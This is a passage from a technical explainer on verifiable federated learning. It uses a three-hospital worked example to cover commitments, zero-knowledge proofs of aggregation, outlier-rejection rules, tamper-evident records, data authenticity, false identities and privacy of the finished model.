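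The design has two drawbacks for hospitals. The raw data have to leave the client, as with any TEE at the server. Attestation also covers only the server, so a phone could encrypt invented data and the system would train on them correctly.

It remains unclear how far outsiders can trust Google's hardware, because Google both makes the privacy promise and provides the servers, an arrangement that *Attestable Audit* advises against. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations, and Google has worked on relying on them less. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines TEEs with a new cryptographic protocol for secure aggregation, so that the hardware isn't the only protection for the data people send.

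## Proving that the server combined the updates correctly

With attested hardware, the members can trust the server's averaging only as far as they trust the chip's manufacturer. A cryptographic proof is a good alternative for this step because proving an average takes far less work than proving training. The server only multiplies each update by a public number and adds up the results. Proofs of training are slow because training also multiplies secret numbers together and applies functions like ReLU.

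If the hospitals were willing to show each other their updates, they wouldn't need a proof, since each could compute the average itself. Members of *ZK-HybridFL* do this with the models that others publish on a shared ledger. Proofs become useful when the updates must stay hidden from the other members or from outsiders.

### Commitments that add up

In round one, the three hospitals changed the weight by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying by a scale of 10 turns these changes into the integers 2, 4 and 1. Each hospital picks a random number o and publishes a Pedersen commitment m·G + o·H to its scaled change m. This example uses small random numbers, but real ones have dozens of digits.

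| Hospital | Change m | Random number o | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2G + 5H |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4G + 3H |
| C | 1 | 8 | 1G + 8H |
| Sum | 7 | 16 | 7G + 16H |

An onlooker sees each commitment as a single group element and can't read off the numbers 2 and 5, but anyone can add the three elements. The server publishes the totals, 7 and 16, and a verifier checks that 7G + 16H equals the sum of the commitments. The new weight is 1.0 + 0.7/3 = 1.233. Cryptographers call commitments that can be added this way *additively homomorphic*.

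Suppose the server leaves out B's change and claims a total of 3. It would need a number o for which 3G + o·H equals the sum of all three commitments. Finding one would break the binding property, which is infeasible as long as nobody knows how G and H are related. The members should therefore derive G and H by hashing a public text, so that no one can choose them with a known relation.

The method also works when each hospital's update is weighted by its number of examples. If B has two examples, the verifier doubles B's commitment, and the result is a commitment to 8 with the random number 6. The example counts have to be public and signed by the hospitals, or the server could choose them.

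For a model with millions of weights, a hospital can use a different public element for each weight and combine them all into one commitment, c = m₁G₁ + m₂G₂ + … + o·H. This is still a single group element of about 32 bytes, and adding the hospitals' commitments still gives a commitment to the totals. The verifier needs the full list of totals to check that combined commitment, but the members receive the list with the new model anyway.

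B can subtract its own change of 4 from the total and learn that A and C together contributed 3. Any exact average of three updates allows this, with or without commitments.

### From members' checks to public ones

VerifyNet, the early system in which clients could check the server's sum, relied on a related tool called a homomorphic hash, a fingerprint that can be computed for a sum from the fingerprints of its parts. Only members who hold the secret values can run the check. Rizzini and colleagues point out that the check also can't tie the sum to a declared list of admitted clients, so a sum can be correct but cover the wrong clients.

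Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, have the server produce evidence that doesn't depend on secret values. Each client signs a commitment to its update and sends the server the update, the random number, the commitment and the signature. The server then proves in zero knowledge that:

- each commitment opens to an update that it holds
- the new model is the sum of those updates
- each client signed its own commitment.

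The commitments and signatures are part of the public statement, so each client can check whether its own are included. The server can't replace a client's update without that client's signature. It also can't add updates from invented clients, as long as the real clients registered their keys beforehand.

With 32 clients, the server took about 15 minutes to prove one aggregation for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, and checking the proof took 7.5 minutes. For ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million weights, proving took 55 minutes and checking took 27. Each client also had to commit to every weight separately, which took 10 to 20 minutes for ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues estimate that the proof for ResNet-18 takes up about 300 kilobytes and the commitments hundreds of megabytes.

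Much of this work looks avoidable for a plain sum, because a member could check the signatures, add the commitments and open the total without a zero-knowledge proof. A proof is more useful when the server follows a more complicated rule or when the commitments can't be added together. For example, the public statement in the 2024 system zkFDL contains ordinary hashes of the updates, which are short but can't be added, so the server has to prove that the updates it summed match the hashes. A program on the Ethereum blockchain checks the proof.

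Proofs for small models are much quicker. Rizzini and colleagues report that VerifBFL, a 2025 system that uses the folding scheme Nova, proved the aggregation of five clients' digit-recognition networks in 2.2 seconds and checked the proof in 0.5 seconds, after a one-time setup of 106 seconds.

Wang and colleagues argue that their proof becomes invalid if the server drops an update. That is true if the statement lists every client's commitment, but the server writes the statement and, as in PoCoFL, could leave B out of it. B would notice, but without a list that the server doesn't control, A and C couldn't tell whether the server had dropped B or B had gone offline.

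### When the server can't see the updates

In zkFL, the server sees every update. Secure aggregation prevents this, but federations that use it can still use commitments. Each hospital includes its random number as an extra entry in its masked update, so the server learns only the totals, 7 and 16.

A server that can't see the clients' updates can't check them. If client C sends a change of 500, the server can detect it only if the total looks implausible, and even then it can't tell which client sent it. The clients therefore have to prove that their hidden updates are within agreed limits.

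*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) adds checks on clients' updates to secure aggregation. Each client sends its masked update with a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the mask correctly and that the unmasked update satisfies a bound. The bound can limit the size of the largest entry (the L∞ norm), the length of the update (the L2 norm) or the number of nonzero entries (the L0 norm).

Earlier systems had the client commit to each entry separately, which multiplied the data it had to send. For an update with 262,000 entries, RoFL, for example, needed 48 times as much communication as sending the update openly. Bell and colleagues use one 256-bit commitment for the whole update. They check its entries through random combinations, which reduces the proof to a single linear equation. In tests on four learning tasks, this added at most 5% to the data sent. A client with a standard laptop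 needed under 80 seconds to prove a limit on the size of 250,000 entries, and the server could check many clients' proofs together.

The masks are a second difficulty, because they only cancel if every client applies the right ones. *ACORN* has two versions that deal with this. ACORN-detect detects a wrong mask but then has to abandon the round, so hospital C could stop the training whenever it liked. ACORN-robust finds the cheating client and removes its contribution. Both clients in a pair commit to the mask they share, and if their commitments differ, the server can tell that one of them is lying. This takes extra rounds of messages, 9 to 13 in total for 1,000 clients.

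*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan et al., 2025) reduces the number of rounds to three for any number of clients. Clients encrypt their updates so that the server can add them without decrypting them, and a small committee of clients then helps the server decrypt only the total. Clients did about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust, but computing a sum was up to 8.9 times as fast, mostly because the server spent less time waiting for replies.

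These protocols suit large federations better than three hospitals. The parameters that Ma and colleagues tested allow for at most 5% dishonest clients, but one dishonest hospital in three is 33%. ACORN-robust and *Armadillo* also assume that the server follows the protocol, although it may try to learn the clients' data. They protect the server from dishonest clients but don't prove that the server's sum is correct. In VPFL, a system described by Rizzini and colleagues, clients prove that their updates are within bounds, and the server proves that the total matches the clients' commitments. With 100 clients and a small digit-recognition network, each client's proof took 92 milliseconds and the server's took 1.3 seconds.

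### What a size limit stops

A size limit stops a client from taking over the model in one round. Suppose the hospitals accept changes of up to 0.5, which allows B's honest update of 0.4. C can no longer send 500, and it can add at most 0.5/3, or about 0.17, to the average in one round.

The limit doesn't restrict the direction of a change, so C can add 0.5 in every round. The global weight then rises until the honest hospitals' changes cancel C's. This happens at a weight of 3.2, where A's change is −0.02 and B's is −0.48. The weight settles there instead of at 2.167, even though every update has passed the check.

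Experiments with larger models are more encouraging. Bell and colleagues review several studies of limits on the L2 norm. One found that the limits were an effective defence against backdoors on a realistic set of handwritten characters. Another concluded that they protect large federations of devices against attacks that aim to make the model worse overall. A third, by the developers of RoFL, found that attackers could still plant backdoors for rare inputs if they kept trying round after round. Few honest examples contradict such a backdoor, so small pushes can add up, as in the example with C.

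### Proving which updates the server left out

Many federations want the server to remove suspicious updates before averaging, but a dishonest server could then drop B's update by calling it an outlier. In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues published a protocol for proving that the server did both the exclusions and the averaging correctly. The server sees the updates in plaintext, but the proofs don't reveal them to anyone else.

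1. Each client scales its update to length 1. It sends the server the scaled update and its original length, and publishes commitments to both.
2. The server adds the scaled updates. The sum, s, shows the direction in which the clients as a group want to move the model.
3. The server compares each scaled update v with s and rejects those that point too far away from it.
4. It restores the remaining updates to their original lengths and averages them.

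The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(s, v) = ⟨s, v⟩ / (‖s‖·‖v‖)

Here ⟨s, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The cosine is 1 if s and v point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server accepts an update if its cosine is at least a public threshold T.

Square roots and divisions are slow to prove, so the protocol avoids them. Because v has length 1, the condition cos(s, v) ≥ T is equivalent, for a positive threshold, to two simpler ones:

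⟨s, v⟩² ≥ T²·‖s‖² and ⟨s, v⟩ ≥ 0

With a single weight, the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so suppose the hospitals train a model with two weights. Their scaled updates add up to s = (0.4, 1.4), so ‖s‖² is 2.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the right-hand side of the first condition is 0.53.

| Hospital | Scaled update v | ⟨s, v⟩ | ⟨s, v⟩² | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.36 | 1.85 | 0.93 | Accepted |
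| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.16 | 1.35 | 0.80 | Accepted |
| C | (−1, 0) | −0.40 | 0.16 | −0.27 | Rejected |

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the minus sign. With a threshold of 0.2, the right-hand side would be about 0.08, so C's 0.16 would pass the first condition even though C points away from the others.

The choice of threshold matters a lot in a small federation. At 0.903, the value Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their speed tests, the server would also have rejected B. A hospital with unusual patients could have its update excluded this way, and the proof would still be valid because the server had followed the rule. The protocol can also use the average cosine as the threshold, but then it rejects at least one participant unless all the cosines are equal.

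#### Hiding who was rejected

For each client, the server commits to a bit, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. It then proves that the bit is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, without revealing the bit. It multiplies each update by its bit before adding, so rejected updates contribute nothing to the sum.

The commitments to the bits also add up, so anyone can compute a commitment to the number of accepted clients, m, without learning m. The server still has to divide by m. If the accepted updates add up to S, it publishes a commitment to the rounded average z and proves that

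−m ≤ 2(m·z − S) ≤ m

This means z is within half a unit of S/m. For example, if S is 7 and m is 3, then z = 2 gives −2 and passes, while z = 3 gives 4 and fails.

Keeping rejections secret denies attackers feedback. If C learned each time whether the server had rejected its update, it could adjust the next one until it just passed. The protection is weaker in a federation of three, where C knows its own update and can compare it with the new model. It also depends on the server not telling C whether it rejected the update.

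#### How well the rule works

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten characters, artificial tables and the sentiment of tweets. They used six kinds of attack, with 10% to 40% of the clients malicious. On average, the model's accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than it would have been without an attack. With their earlier method, which is impractical to prove, it was 1.8 points lower. This suggests that making the rule provable reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

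Taking the median of each weight instead of the average lost 0.028, so the new rule's advantage over this simple method is negligible. The new rule's real advantage is that the median requires sorting, which takes a lot of computation to prove for large models. Three other detection methods lost between 0.10 and 0.22 because each failed badly against at least one attack. Against an attack called STATOPT, with 40% malicious clients, the new rule reached about 75% accuracy on the tweets, compared with 79% for the median. The attacks were untargeted, so the tests provide little evidence about backdoors.

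The cosine test also ignores an update's length. An update that points in the right direction but is a thousand times too long passes, and the server restores its original length before averaging. The protocol limits the size of the numbers enough to keep the arithmetic from wrapping around, but the hospitals should add their own limit on update length.

#### What the proof costs

The prototype made and checked its proofs within minutes at the sizes tested, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues also counted operations to estimate how long a faster implementation would take.

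| Weights | Clients | Making the proof | Checking it | Extra checking if clients prove their scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 168 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 168 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 1,682 s |

The last column matters if a client might be working with the server. Suppose C submits (−10, 0) as its "scaled" update and the server deliberately ignores that its length is 10. The sum becomes (−8.6, 1.4), which points mostly in C's direction. A and B now have negative products with the sum, so the rule rejects both honest hospitals and accepts only C. To prevent this, each client can prove that its update has length 1, which takes an estimated 16 seconds for 100,000 weights and 156 seconds for a million.

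#### The assumptions of the theorem

Lesaignoux and colleagues prove that a server can't get a wrong result accepted, except with negligible probability, and that the published evidence reveals nothing about individual updates beyond what the result itself implies. The theorem assumes that:

- the commitments are hiding and binding
- the proof systems are complete, zero-knowledge and knowledge-sound
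- the hash function used to make the proofs non-interactive behaves like a random function
- nobody can forge a client's submission, reuse it in another round or submit twice in one round
- the public record is append-only and fixes one final list of submissions for each round
- clients prove their scaling, or no client colludes with the server to get a wrongly scaled update accepted.

The cryptographic assumptions are standard, but a federation has to meet the others itself, including providing the record. The theorem does not establish that the rejected clients were malicious. The method needs an honest majority to identify malicious clients correctly, and the evidence that it does so comes from the experiments.

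### A record that the server can't rewrite

The hospitals can keep an append-only record as a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. The latest hash fixes the whole history, since changing an old entry would change every later hash.

1. Before an agreed deadline, each hospital adds its signed commitment to the record.
2. At the deadline, the list for the round becomes final.
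3. The server adds the new total, its evidence and a hash of the new model.
4. Before training again, each hospital checks that the model it received matches the hash in the record.

The verifier takes the list of commitments from the record, not from the server. If the server drops B's update, the verifier still includes B's commitment in the sum, so the server's total of 3 fails the check. In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, leaving out a submission changes the statement the verifier constructs, so the server's proof becomes invalid.

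The deadline has to be unambiguous, or the server could claim that B's commitment arrived late. B must also be able to add its entry without the server's help. If the server kept the only copy of the record, it could refuse the entry, and nobody else would know that B had tried. To prevent this, each hospital can keep a copy and send its entries directly to the others.

A server that maintains the record could also keep two versions of it, one where the model after round one is 1.233 and another where it is 1.0. Both are valid chains, so A and C would each find that their model matches the record they were shown. They would discover the second version only if they compared the latest hashes over a channel the server doesn't control. If the server has to sign the latest hash after each round, two different signed hashes for the same round prove to anyone that it cheated.

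The hospitals should compare hashes of the new model before they train on it, because a server that sends out specially made models can learn from the updates as soon as it receives them. The security proofs for *ACORN* assume that the server doesn't send such models, and Bell and colleagues recommend that clients compare hashes to rule this out.

These protections take little work, but few systems include them. Of the 13 systems that Rizzini and colleagues reviewed, three ensure that every member gets the same result, and two ensure that the server admits the right submissions.

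Pedersen commitments hide their contents perfectly, so publishing them permanently doesn't reveal patient data. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that a future quantum computer could break the binding property but couldn't recover old updates from the record. To cheat, an attacker would need the quantum computer at the time of the aggregation.

### When a blockchain adds something

A blockchain is an append-only record that many computers maintain together, using a protocol to agree on new entries. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish two ways a federation can use one. It can store its hashes there for later inspection, or it can have programs on the blockchain check the proofs and reject any model without a valid proof. Most of the blockchain-based systems they reviewed check proofs on the blockchain.

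For three hospitals that know one another, a signed log with three copies is probably enough. Each can compare hashes with the other two by email, and one honest hospital with a complete copy can expose a change to the history. A blockchain helps when this arrangement breaks down:

- The members don't know one another or change often, so they have no reliable way to compare hashes.
- Outsiders need to rely on the record, and all the members together might have a reason to rewrite it.
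- The federation wants to pay members or confiscate deposits automatically, depending on whether a proof is valid.

A regulator who worries only about the second problem could keep its own copy of the log instead.

The main drawback is that members must wait for an entry to become final before they rely on it, which takes about an hour on Bitcoin and 15 minutes on Ethereum, according to Wang and colleagues. Over 100 rounds, the waiting would add up to about 100 hours on Bitcoin or 25 on Ethereum. A private blockchain run by the members could be faster, but outsiders would again have to trust the members.

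Storage on a public blockchain is also expensive. Ethereum charges for it in units called gas, and storing a one-megabyte model takes at least 625 million units, compared with 20,000 for a hash. Federations therefore store only the hash, and somebody else must keep the commitments and models. Without them, the hash is useless to an auditor.

Removing the server doesn't remove every trusted party. In *ZK-HybridFL*, members confirm one another's updates on a ledger, with votes weighted by the tokens they have staked, but a committee still sets up the keys for the proofs and chooses the first blocks. The proofs show how well each model did on its owner's private test data, but they don't show that anyone combined the models correctly.

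Neither a log nor a blockchain can show whether ten registered members are ten separate organisations. Someone who creates many identities can submit many updates, each with a valid signature, and outvote the honest members in a test like the cosine rule. Rizzini and colleagues found that none of the systems they reviewed fully solves this problem. Three hospitals can solve it by signing a contract with one another, but a federation that anyone can join needs another way to check who its members are.

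## What a federation may conclude when every check passes

Suppose the three hospitals have adopted every safeguard available. Each has registered a commitment to its data and sends valid evidence with every update, the server proves its averaging, and all three hold identical copies of the record. They would like to conclude that the final model is the one honest members would have produced. That conclusion rests on six premises:

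1. The specification describes what the members wanted.
2. The registered data are genuine.
3. Each update follows from the registered data by the agreed rule.
4. The server combined exactly the admitted updates.
5. Every member sees the same record.
6. The cryptography or hardware behind the evidence holds.

The checks test the premises about the updates, the averaging and the record. The hospitals need other grounds for accepting the premises about the specification, the data and the underlying cryptography or hardware. Without those premises, passing every check supports only the narrower conclusion that the agreed procedure can produce this model from the data the members registered.

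### Whether the specification is the right one

A verifier checks whether a computation matches its specification, so a computation that follows a poor specification still passes every check. For example, three honest hospitals reached 2.235 instead of 2.167 because their specification called for five training steps per round.

George and colleagues say that their framework makes a federation's rules verifiable but doesn't choose them. Their simulations show that a rule can work as intended and still worsen another result the members wanted. In one simulation, 100 clients learned four tasks in turn, and a rule limited how much an update could harm performance on earlier tasks. As in their test of the error condition, some clients sent useless models in two of the rounds. After the fourth task, accuracy on the first was 32.9% with the rule and 18.8% without it, but accuracy on the fourth was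 21.4% with the rule and 28.5% without it.

In another simulation, each client adapted the shared model to its own data. Enforcing a rule about that adaptation raised the adapted models' accuracy from 83.7% to 90.5% but lowered the shared model's accuracy from 55.7% to 36.9%. For hospitals that wanted a good shared model, this would have been the wrong rule to enforce, even with valid proofs that every client had followed it.

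A mistake in the proof's equations does similar damage. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) found that the verifier for a proof of linear regression did not check that the prediction errors matched the labels. A trainer could have proved a gradient computed from errors unrelated to its data until Sharma added the missing check.

### A false record, honestly processed

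Hospital C's real data point is (1, 2), but before training it registers (1, −8) instead. It then follows every rule. Its gradient at w = 1.0 is (1 + 8)·1 = 9, so its new weight is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. The average weight falls from 1.233 to 2.7/3 = 0.9.

Every proof verifies because every statement is true. C correctly computed its update from the point it had registered, and the server averaged the three updates correctly. If the hospitals continue training, the global weight settles at 0.5 instead of 2.167. The model then predicts 0.5 for A's patient, whose real value is 3.

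The evidence would look the same if a clerk at C had mistyped the value, or if C's patient really had a value of −8, in which case 0.9 would be the right answer. Whether the model is correct depends on the patient's true value, which no check on the computation can establish.

People who design these systems generally agree on this. Su and colleagues put poisoned data outside the scope of their audits, and Rizzini and colleagues note that poisoning remains possible even when a federation verifies both the data binding and the training.

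#### How much a proof of training still helps

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which a client corrupts its training data, from model poisoning, in which it alters the update directly. Model poisoning is the stronger attack because the update needn't come from any training. One such attack, ALIE, uses statistics of the honest updates to choose harmful values that still look plausible. A proof of training blocks it unless the attacker can find data that lead to the same update.

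With a single weight, C can easily find data that justifies the update it wants, such as the point (1, 11) for an update of 2.0. In a network with millions of weights, finding records whose gradients combine into the desired update is probably much harder. The proof does stop C from changing the registered label between rounds.

Averaging also weakens the attack when there are many members. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites quantitative work in which mislabelled data did little harm to federated models because the honest updates diluted its effect. In a federation of 99 hospitals, 33 with each of the three data points, one false label of −8 would move the final weight only from 2.167 to 2.116. Dilution protects a federation of three hospitals much less.

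### Vouching for the data

*Input authenticity* means that data are what their owner claims. A computation can't establish this, so someone at or near the source has to vouch for the data, and the federation has to trust them.

Lee, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning*, give this job to the measuring device.

1. A certificate authority signs the public key of a medical device that has passed certification.
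2. The hospital proves in zero knowledge that the certificate is valid, and a program on a blockchain registers the device without learning its key.
3. The device signs each measurement.
4. The hospital's proof of training also covers the signatures, so outsiders never see the measurements.

C would have no signature for −8 and couldn't produce the proof. Lee and colleagues report only a marginal overhead compared with a similar system that doesn't check signatures.

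The members now have to trust the certificate authority, the device's manufacturer and whoever installed the device. They also have to trust the organiser of the training, which generates the keys for the proofs, because anyone who kept the secret values from that step could forge proofs. C can still choose which patients to leave out or attach the sensor to the wrong person. A blood-pressure monitor signs only blood-pressure readings, so if the label is a diagnosis, it comes from a doctor C employs.

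*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) proposes checking data against a physical signal instead. The frequency of mains electricity wavers slightly, and recordings can pick up the pattern. A server in each regional grid logs the frequency, and a mismatch between the log and the pattern in the data indicates that someone altered or fabricated the data. This ties data to a time and place, as long as the server's log is accurate. C could probably pass the test by keeping a genuine recording and changing only its label.

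A third option is an outside party that knows the records. *Falafel* relies on a trusted auditor for this. Sharma's protocol offers another way, although it addresses a different dispute, in which a bank suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. The bank publishes a commitment to its records. The company then proves its training and proves whether each training record is in the bank's set, without showing the auditor any of the data. In tests on credit-card data, the protocol identified every record that came from the bank and wrongly flagged none. The membership check added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record.

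The hospitals could use the same check in reverse. If an outside laboratory had committed to its original test results, C would have to prove that each of its training records was among them. The point (1, 2) would pass and (1, −8) would not. The members would then trust the laboratory, and C could still choose which genuine records to use.

Registration helps even when nobody vouches for the data beforehand. An inspector can later ask C to open its commitment and compare the record with the patient's file. C can't switch back to (1, 2), so it must either show the false value or refuse. Someone still has to carry out the inspection, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which links proofs of training to the origin of the data, also relies on the surrounding audit to establish that the claimed data are accurate.

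George and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act similarly treats whether data are genuine and representative as a matter of data governance, a duty of the organisations involved. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

### Rules that limit the damage

A federation that can't tell whether data are genuine can still restrict what they contain. C can prove in zero knowledge that its committed label lies in an agreed range, or that its update stays under a size limit. The table shows what C can achieve with one false label if it trains correctly and wants to pass every round.

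| Rule | Labels that C can register | Where the global weight can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Anywhere |
| No update changes the weight by more than 0.5 | −3.8 to 6 | 1.2 to 2.833 |
| Labels lie between 0 and 5 | 0 to 5 | 1.833 to 2.667 |

The range rule works better here because it uses medical knowledge about plausible values. It also excludes any real patient whose values fall outside the range, so the members have to trust whoever set it.

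George and colleagues require a client's new model to fit its committed data well enough. The effect of this error condition depends heavily on whether the federation also checks the training. Suppose the limit is 2. The honest updates from round one have errors of 1.62, 0.72 and 0.405, so all three pass. C's update of 0.1 has an error of 32.8 on the false point and fails. But if the federation checks only the error, C can send −8, which fits the false point perfectly. The average then drops to −1.8, far worse than if C had trained honestly on the same false point with no error condition.

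The same policy ties a client's influence on the average to the size of its committed dataset. This stops C from claiming eight examples when it has registered one. C could still register eight copies of the same record, unless another rule requires the records to differ.

Proving the rule on adapted models took a client 640 seconds, eight times as long as proving the error condition, and a verifier checked the proof in under 4 seconds. Each proof covered only two small images, so a realistic hospital dataset would take much longer.

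Rules that exclude outliers use only the updates. With one weight, the cosine rule of Lesaignoux and colleagues compares the directions in which the hospitals' updates move it. At first, A and B push the weight up and C pushes it down, so the server rejects C. By the start of round eight, the weight has reached 2.04, which is above B's own best value of 2, so B starts to push down as well. B and C outnumber A, so the server rejects A, and C's update pulls the weight down to 1.53. This repeats every six rounds.

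The rule also does harm when everyone is honest, because it rejects A whenever the weight is above 2, so the weight settles at 2.0 instead of 2.167. An example with one weight exaggerates the problem, since updates to a large model can differ in many directions. But even in a large model, a false record and an unusual patient can lead to the same update.

### When someone else does the training

An update can follow from A's data even if A didn't compute it. A hospital without GPUs might send the work to a cloud company, and a sensor might send it to a nearby computer. *SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (Alkharsh, Abadi et al., 2026) reviews 29 systems in which clients outsource training. Another party does all of a client's training in 10 of them and part of it in the other 19.

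Of the systems reviewed, only WW-FL ties the result to the current round and model, gives assurance that the other party did the agreed work, and makes admission depend on the outcome of the check. Three others tie results to the round and act on failed checks but can't show that the work took place. VerifyVFL lets the data owner check the gradients it gets back but doesn't establish that they belong to the current round.

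In an experiment with Raspberry Pi computers as data owners, a workstation did part of the training and authenticated its replies with a secret key. The authentication covered each reply's content, task, round, batch and model state. An attacker without the key tried 24 times to alter, replay or mix up messages, and the authentication stopped every attempt. The workstation, which held the key, then cheated 180 times by doing only part of the work, reusing old results, reversing gradients or substituting other values, and all 180 results passed the authentication check. Reusing old results cut the workstation's computing time by a median of 56%.

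Delegation can also expose the data. In one test, the owner encrypted its records, but the workstation received the model's prediction error for each record unencrypted. Training started with all weights at zero, so the first prediction was zero and the first error was the patient's heart rate with a minus sign. If the hospitals had started from w = 0, C's first error would have been 0 − 2 = −2, which reveals its label.

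In another test, the owners kept their labels private and exchanged only intermediate values and gradients with the workstation. A simple classifier could still infer from the gradients which of 12 physical activities a person was doing, with 92% balanced accuracy, compared with 8% for guessing. The model being trained reached only about 40% on its test data.

Encryption also removed the benefit of delegating. The owner's device spent 28 to 40 milliseconds of processor time on each encrypted configuration, compared with 8 milliseconds for training locally, and the data it sent rose from 0.009 to 16 megabytes. The model had only 12 inputs, so the results may differ for larger models.

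If A delegates its training to the cloud company, that company has to supply the proof, attestation or audit, because A's signature would show only that A passed on the result. The evidence has to include A's commitment and identify the current round.

### Missing members and invented ones

The server can combine the admitted updates correctly even if an honest member's update is missing or a dishonest member has submitted several. Usynin and colleagues note that a participant can halt training indefinitely by sending nothing. If the specification requires all three updates, C can stop the run at any time. If two are enough, C can choose in each round whether to take part, and leaving out its update changes the first average from 1.233 to 1.3.

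The other hospitals can't tell whether C refused to send its evidence or had a technical fault. In the framework of George and colleagues, the server abandons a round if too few updates qualify, but its security guarantees don't cover members who block the process. The hospitals need a deadline and a contract that treats repeated silence as a breach, whatever the cause.

False identities are a more serious threat. Suppose C registers two more "hospitals", D and E, each with the point (1, −8). All three train correctly and submit valid evidence. The first average is (1.2 + 1.4 + 3·0.1)/5 = 0.58. The cosine rule gives a worse result because C, D and E now form the majority. The server rejects A and B in every round, proves that it did so correctly, and the weight moves towards −8.

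Rizzini and colleagues write that neither freshness nor correct admission prevents this without some outside anchor for identities, such as deposits, quotas, attested identities or agreements between institutions. The certified devices of Lee and colleagues also make each extra identity more expensive, because C would need another device for each one, but C could buy them.

### What the finished model reveals

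Usynin and colleagues distinguish *input privacy*, which concerns who can see the data, from *output privacy*, which concerns what people can learn from the result. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure aggregation protect the inputs but have no effect on what the finished model reveals.

Suppose B and C know that A's patient has x = 1. The final weight is 13/6, which is the best fit to all three points. B and C pool their own points, (2, 4) and (1, 2), and solve

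(y + 8 + 2)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 13/6

to get A's value, y = 3. They haven't broken any rule, and all the evidence is valid. A model trained on thousands of patients doesn't allow such a simple calculation, but Usynin and colleagues cite many attacks that have extracted sensitive information from jointly trained models.

The standard protection is differential privacy, and evidence can show that the members added the agreed noise. With this noise, honest members could have produced many different models, so the members can conclude from the evidence only that they drew this one properly.

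### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The last premise is that the evidence is reliable, and the three methods can fail in different ways. An auditor can lie, a proof system can rest on a broken assumption or faulty equations, and a signing key can leak from a chip.

| | Recomputation | Cryptographic proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor, a second provider or a committee | Anyone, if the proof is public | Anyone who accepts the manufacturer's certificates |
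| What members must trust | At least one honest party that repeats the work | The cryptographic assumptions, the equations and, in some systems, whoever generated the keys | The manufacturer, and the physical security of the chip |
| Who sees the data | Whoever repeats the work, unless it runs in protected hardware or on data split among a committee | Only the member | Only the member, if it trains on its own machine |
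| Extra cost | At least one more training run for a full check, or about 4–19% more time for sampled checks on the trainer's machine | About 100 to over 10,000 times the training step | About 5–20% more time |
| Largest model shown | 8 billion weights, fine-tuned by Arun and colleagues | 10 million weights if all of them change, 13 billion if most stay fixed | GPT-2, in a federation of four clients |

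The 13 billion entry for proofs refers to a single fine-tuning step, not to Liang and colleagues' proof about a finished model of the same size. The entry for attested hardware is the largest model in a published federated experiment that recorded every task. It is small because few people have run such experiments, and much larger models seem feasible because the overhead is low.

### How many claims existing systems cover

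Rizzini and colleagues counted how many of their 13 systems support each of the seven claims about a federation. They also used their own judgement to score how easy each claim is to implement.

| Claim | Systems, out of 13 | What the work grows with | Ease, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | 2 | Size of the dataset | 4 |
| Correct local training | 6 | Epochs, dataset and model | 1 |
| Admissible update | 5 | Size of the model | 3 |
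| Freshness | 1 | Nothing | 5 |
| Correct admission | 2 | Number of clients | 4.5 |
| Correct aggregation | 10 | Number of clients and size of the model | 2 |
| One story told to all | 3 | Nothing | 5 |

Researchers have mostly worked on aggregation, which is well suited to proofs and protected hardware. The claims that are easiest to verify have received much less attention. Only one system covers freshness, although checking it usually takes little more than including the round number and a fresh challenge in the evidence.

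Counting six systems for local training overstates the assurance they give. SecureFL protects only the last layers of the network, Li and colleagues' system repeats only a sample of the training, and Sentinel records the training from outside. Federify proves the training of a naive Bayes classifier, a very simple model. In zkPPFL, training a small network on 75 flower measurements takes 90,000 proofs, one for each measurement in each of 1,200 iterations.

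Rizzini and colleagues conclude that no system meets all seven claims, but their overhead table has entries for VerifiableFL under all seven. They describe VerifiableFL as the most complete design, though it depends on exclaves, which aren't yet commercially available. VerifiableFL is also the only system with an entry for freshness, so none of the other 12 can meet all seven claims. A hospital could still add support for several of the missing claims to an existing system with little overhead.

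### Why separate proofs may not add up

A federation could try to cover all seven claims by combining several systems, but this works only if the evidence from each refers to the same things. Sharma's protocol shows how this can fail. It uses one commitment to the data, arranged by column, for the proof of training and another, arranged by record, for the check on the data's origin, but does not prove that the two contain the same data. If the hospitals used it, C could commit to (1, −8) for the training proof and (1, 2) for the origin check. Both the training proof and the proof that C's record came from the laboratory would verify. Sharma explicitly assumes that the two commitments match and calls proving this the most important problem for future work.

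Alkharsh and colleagues found similar breaks in the systems they reviewed and call them a "composition gap". One mechanism may show that a result belongs to round two, and another may show that somebody did the required computation, even though nothing shows that the computation produced that result.

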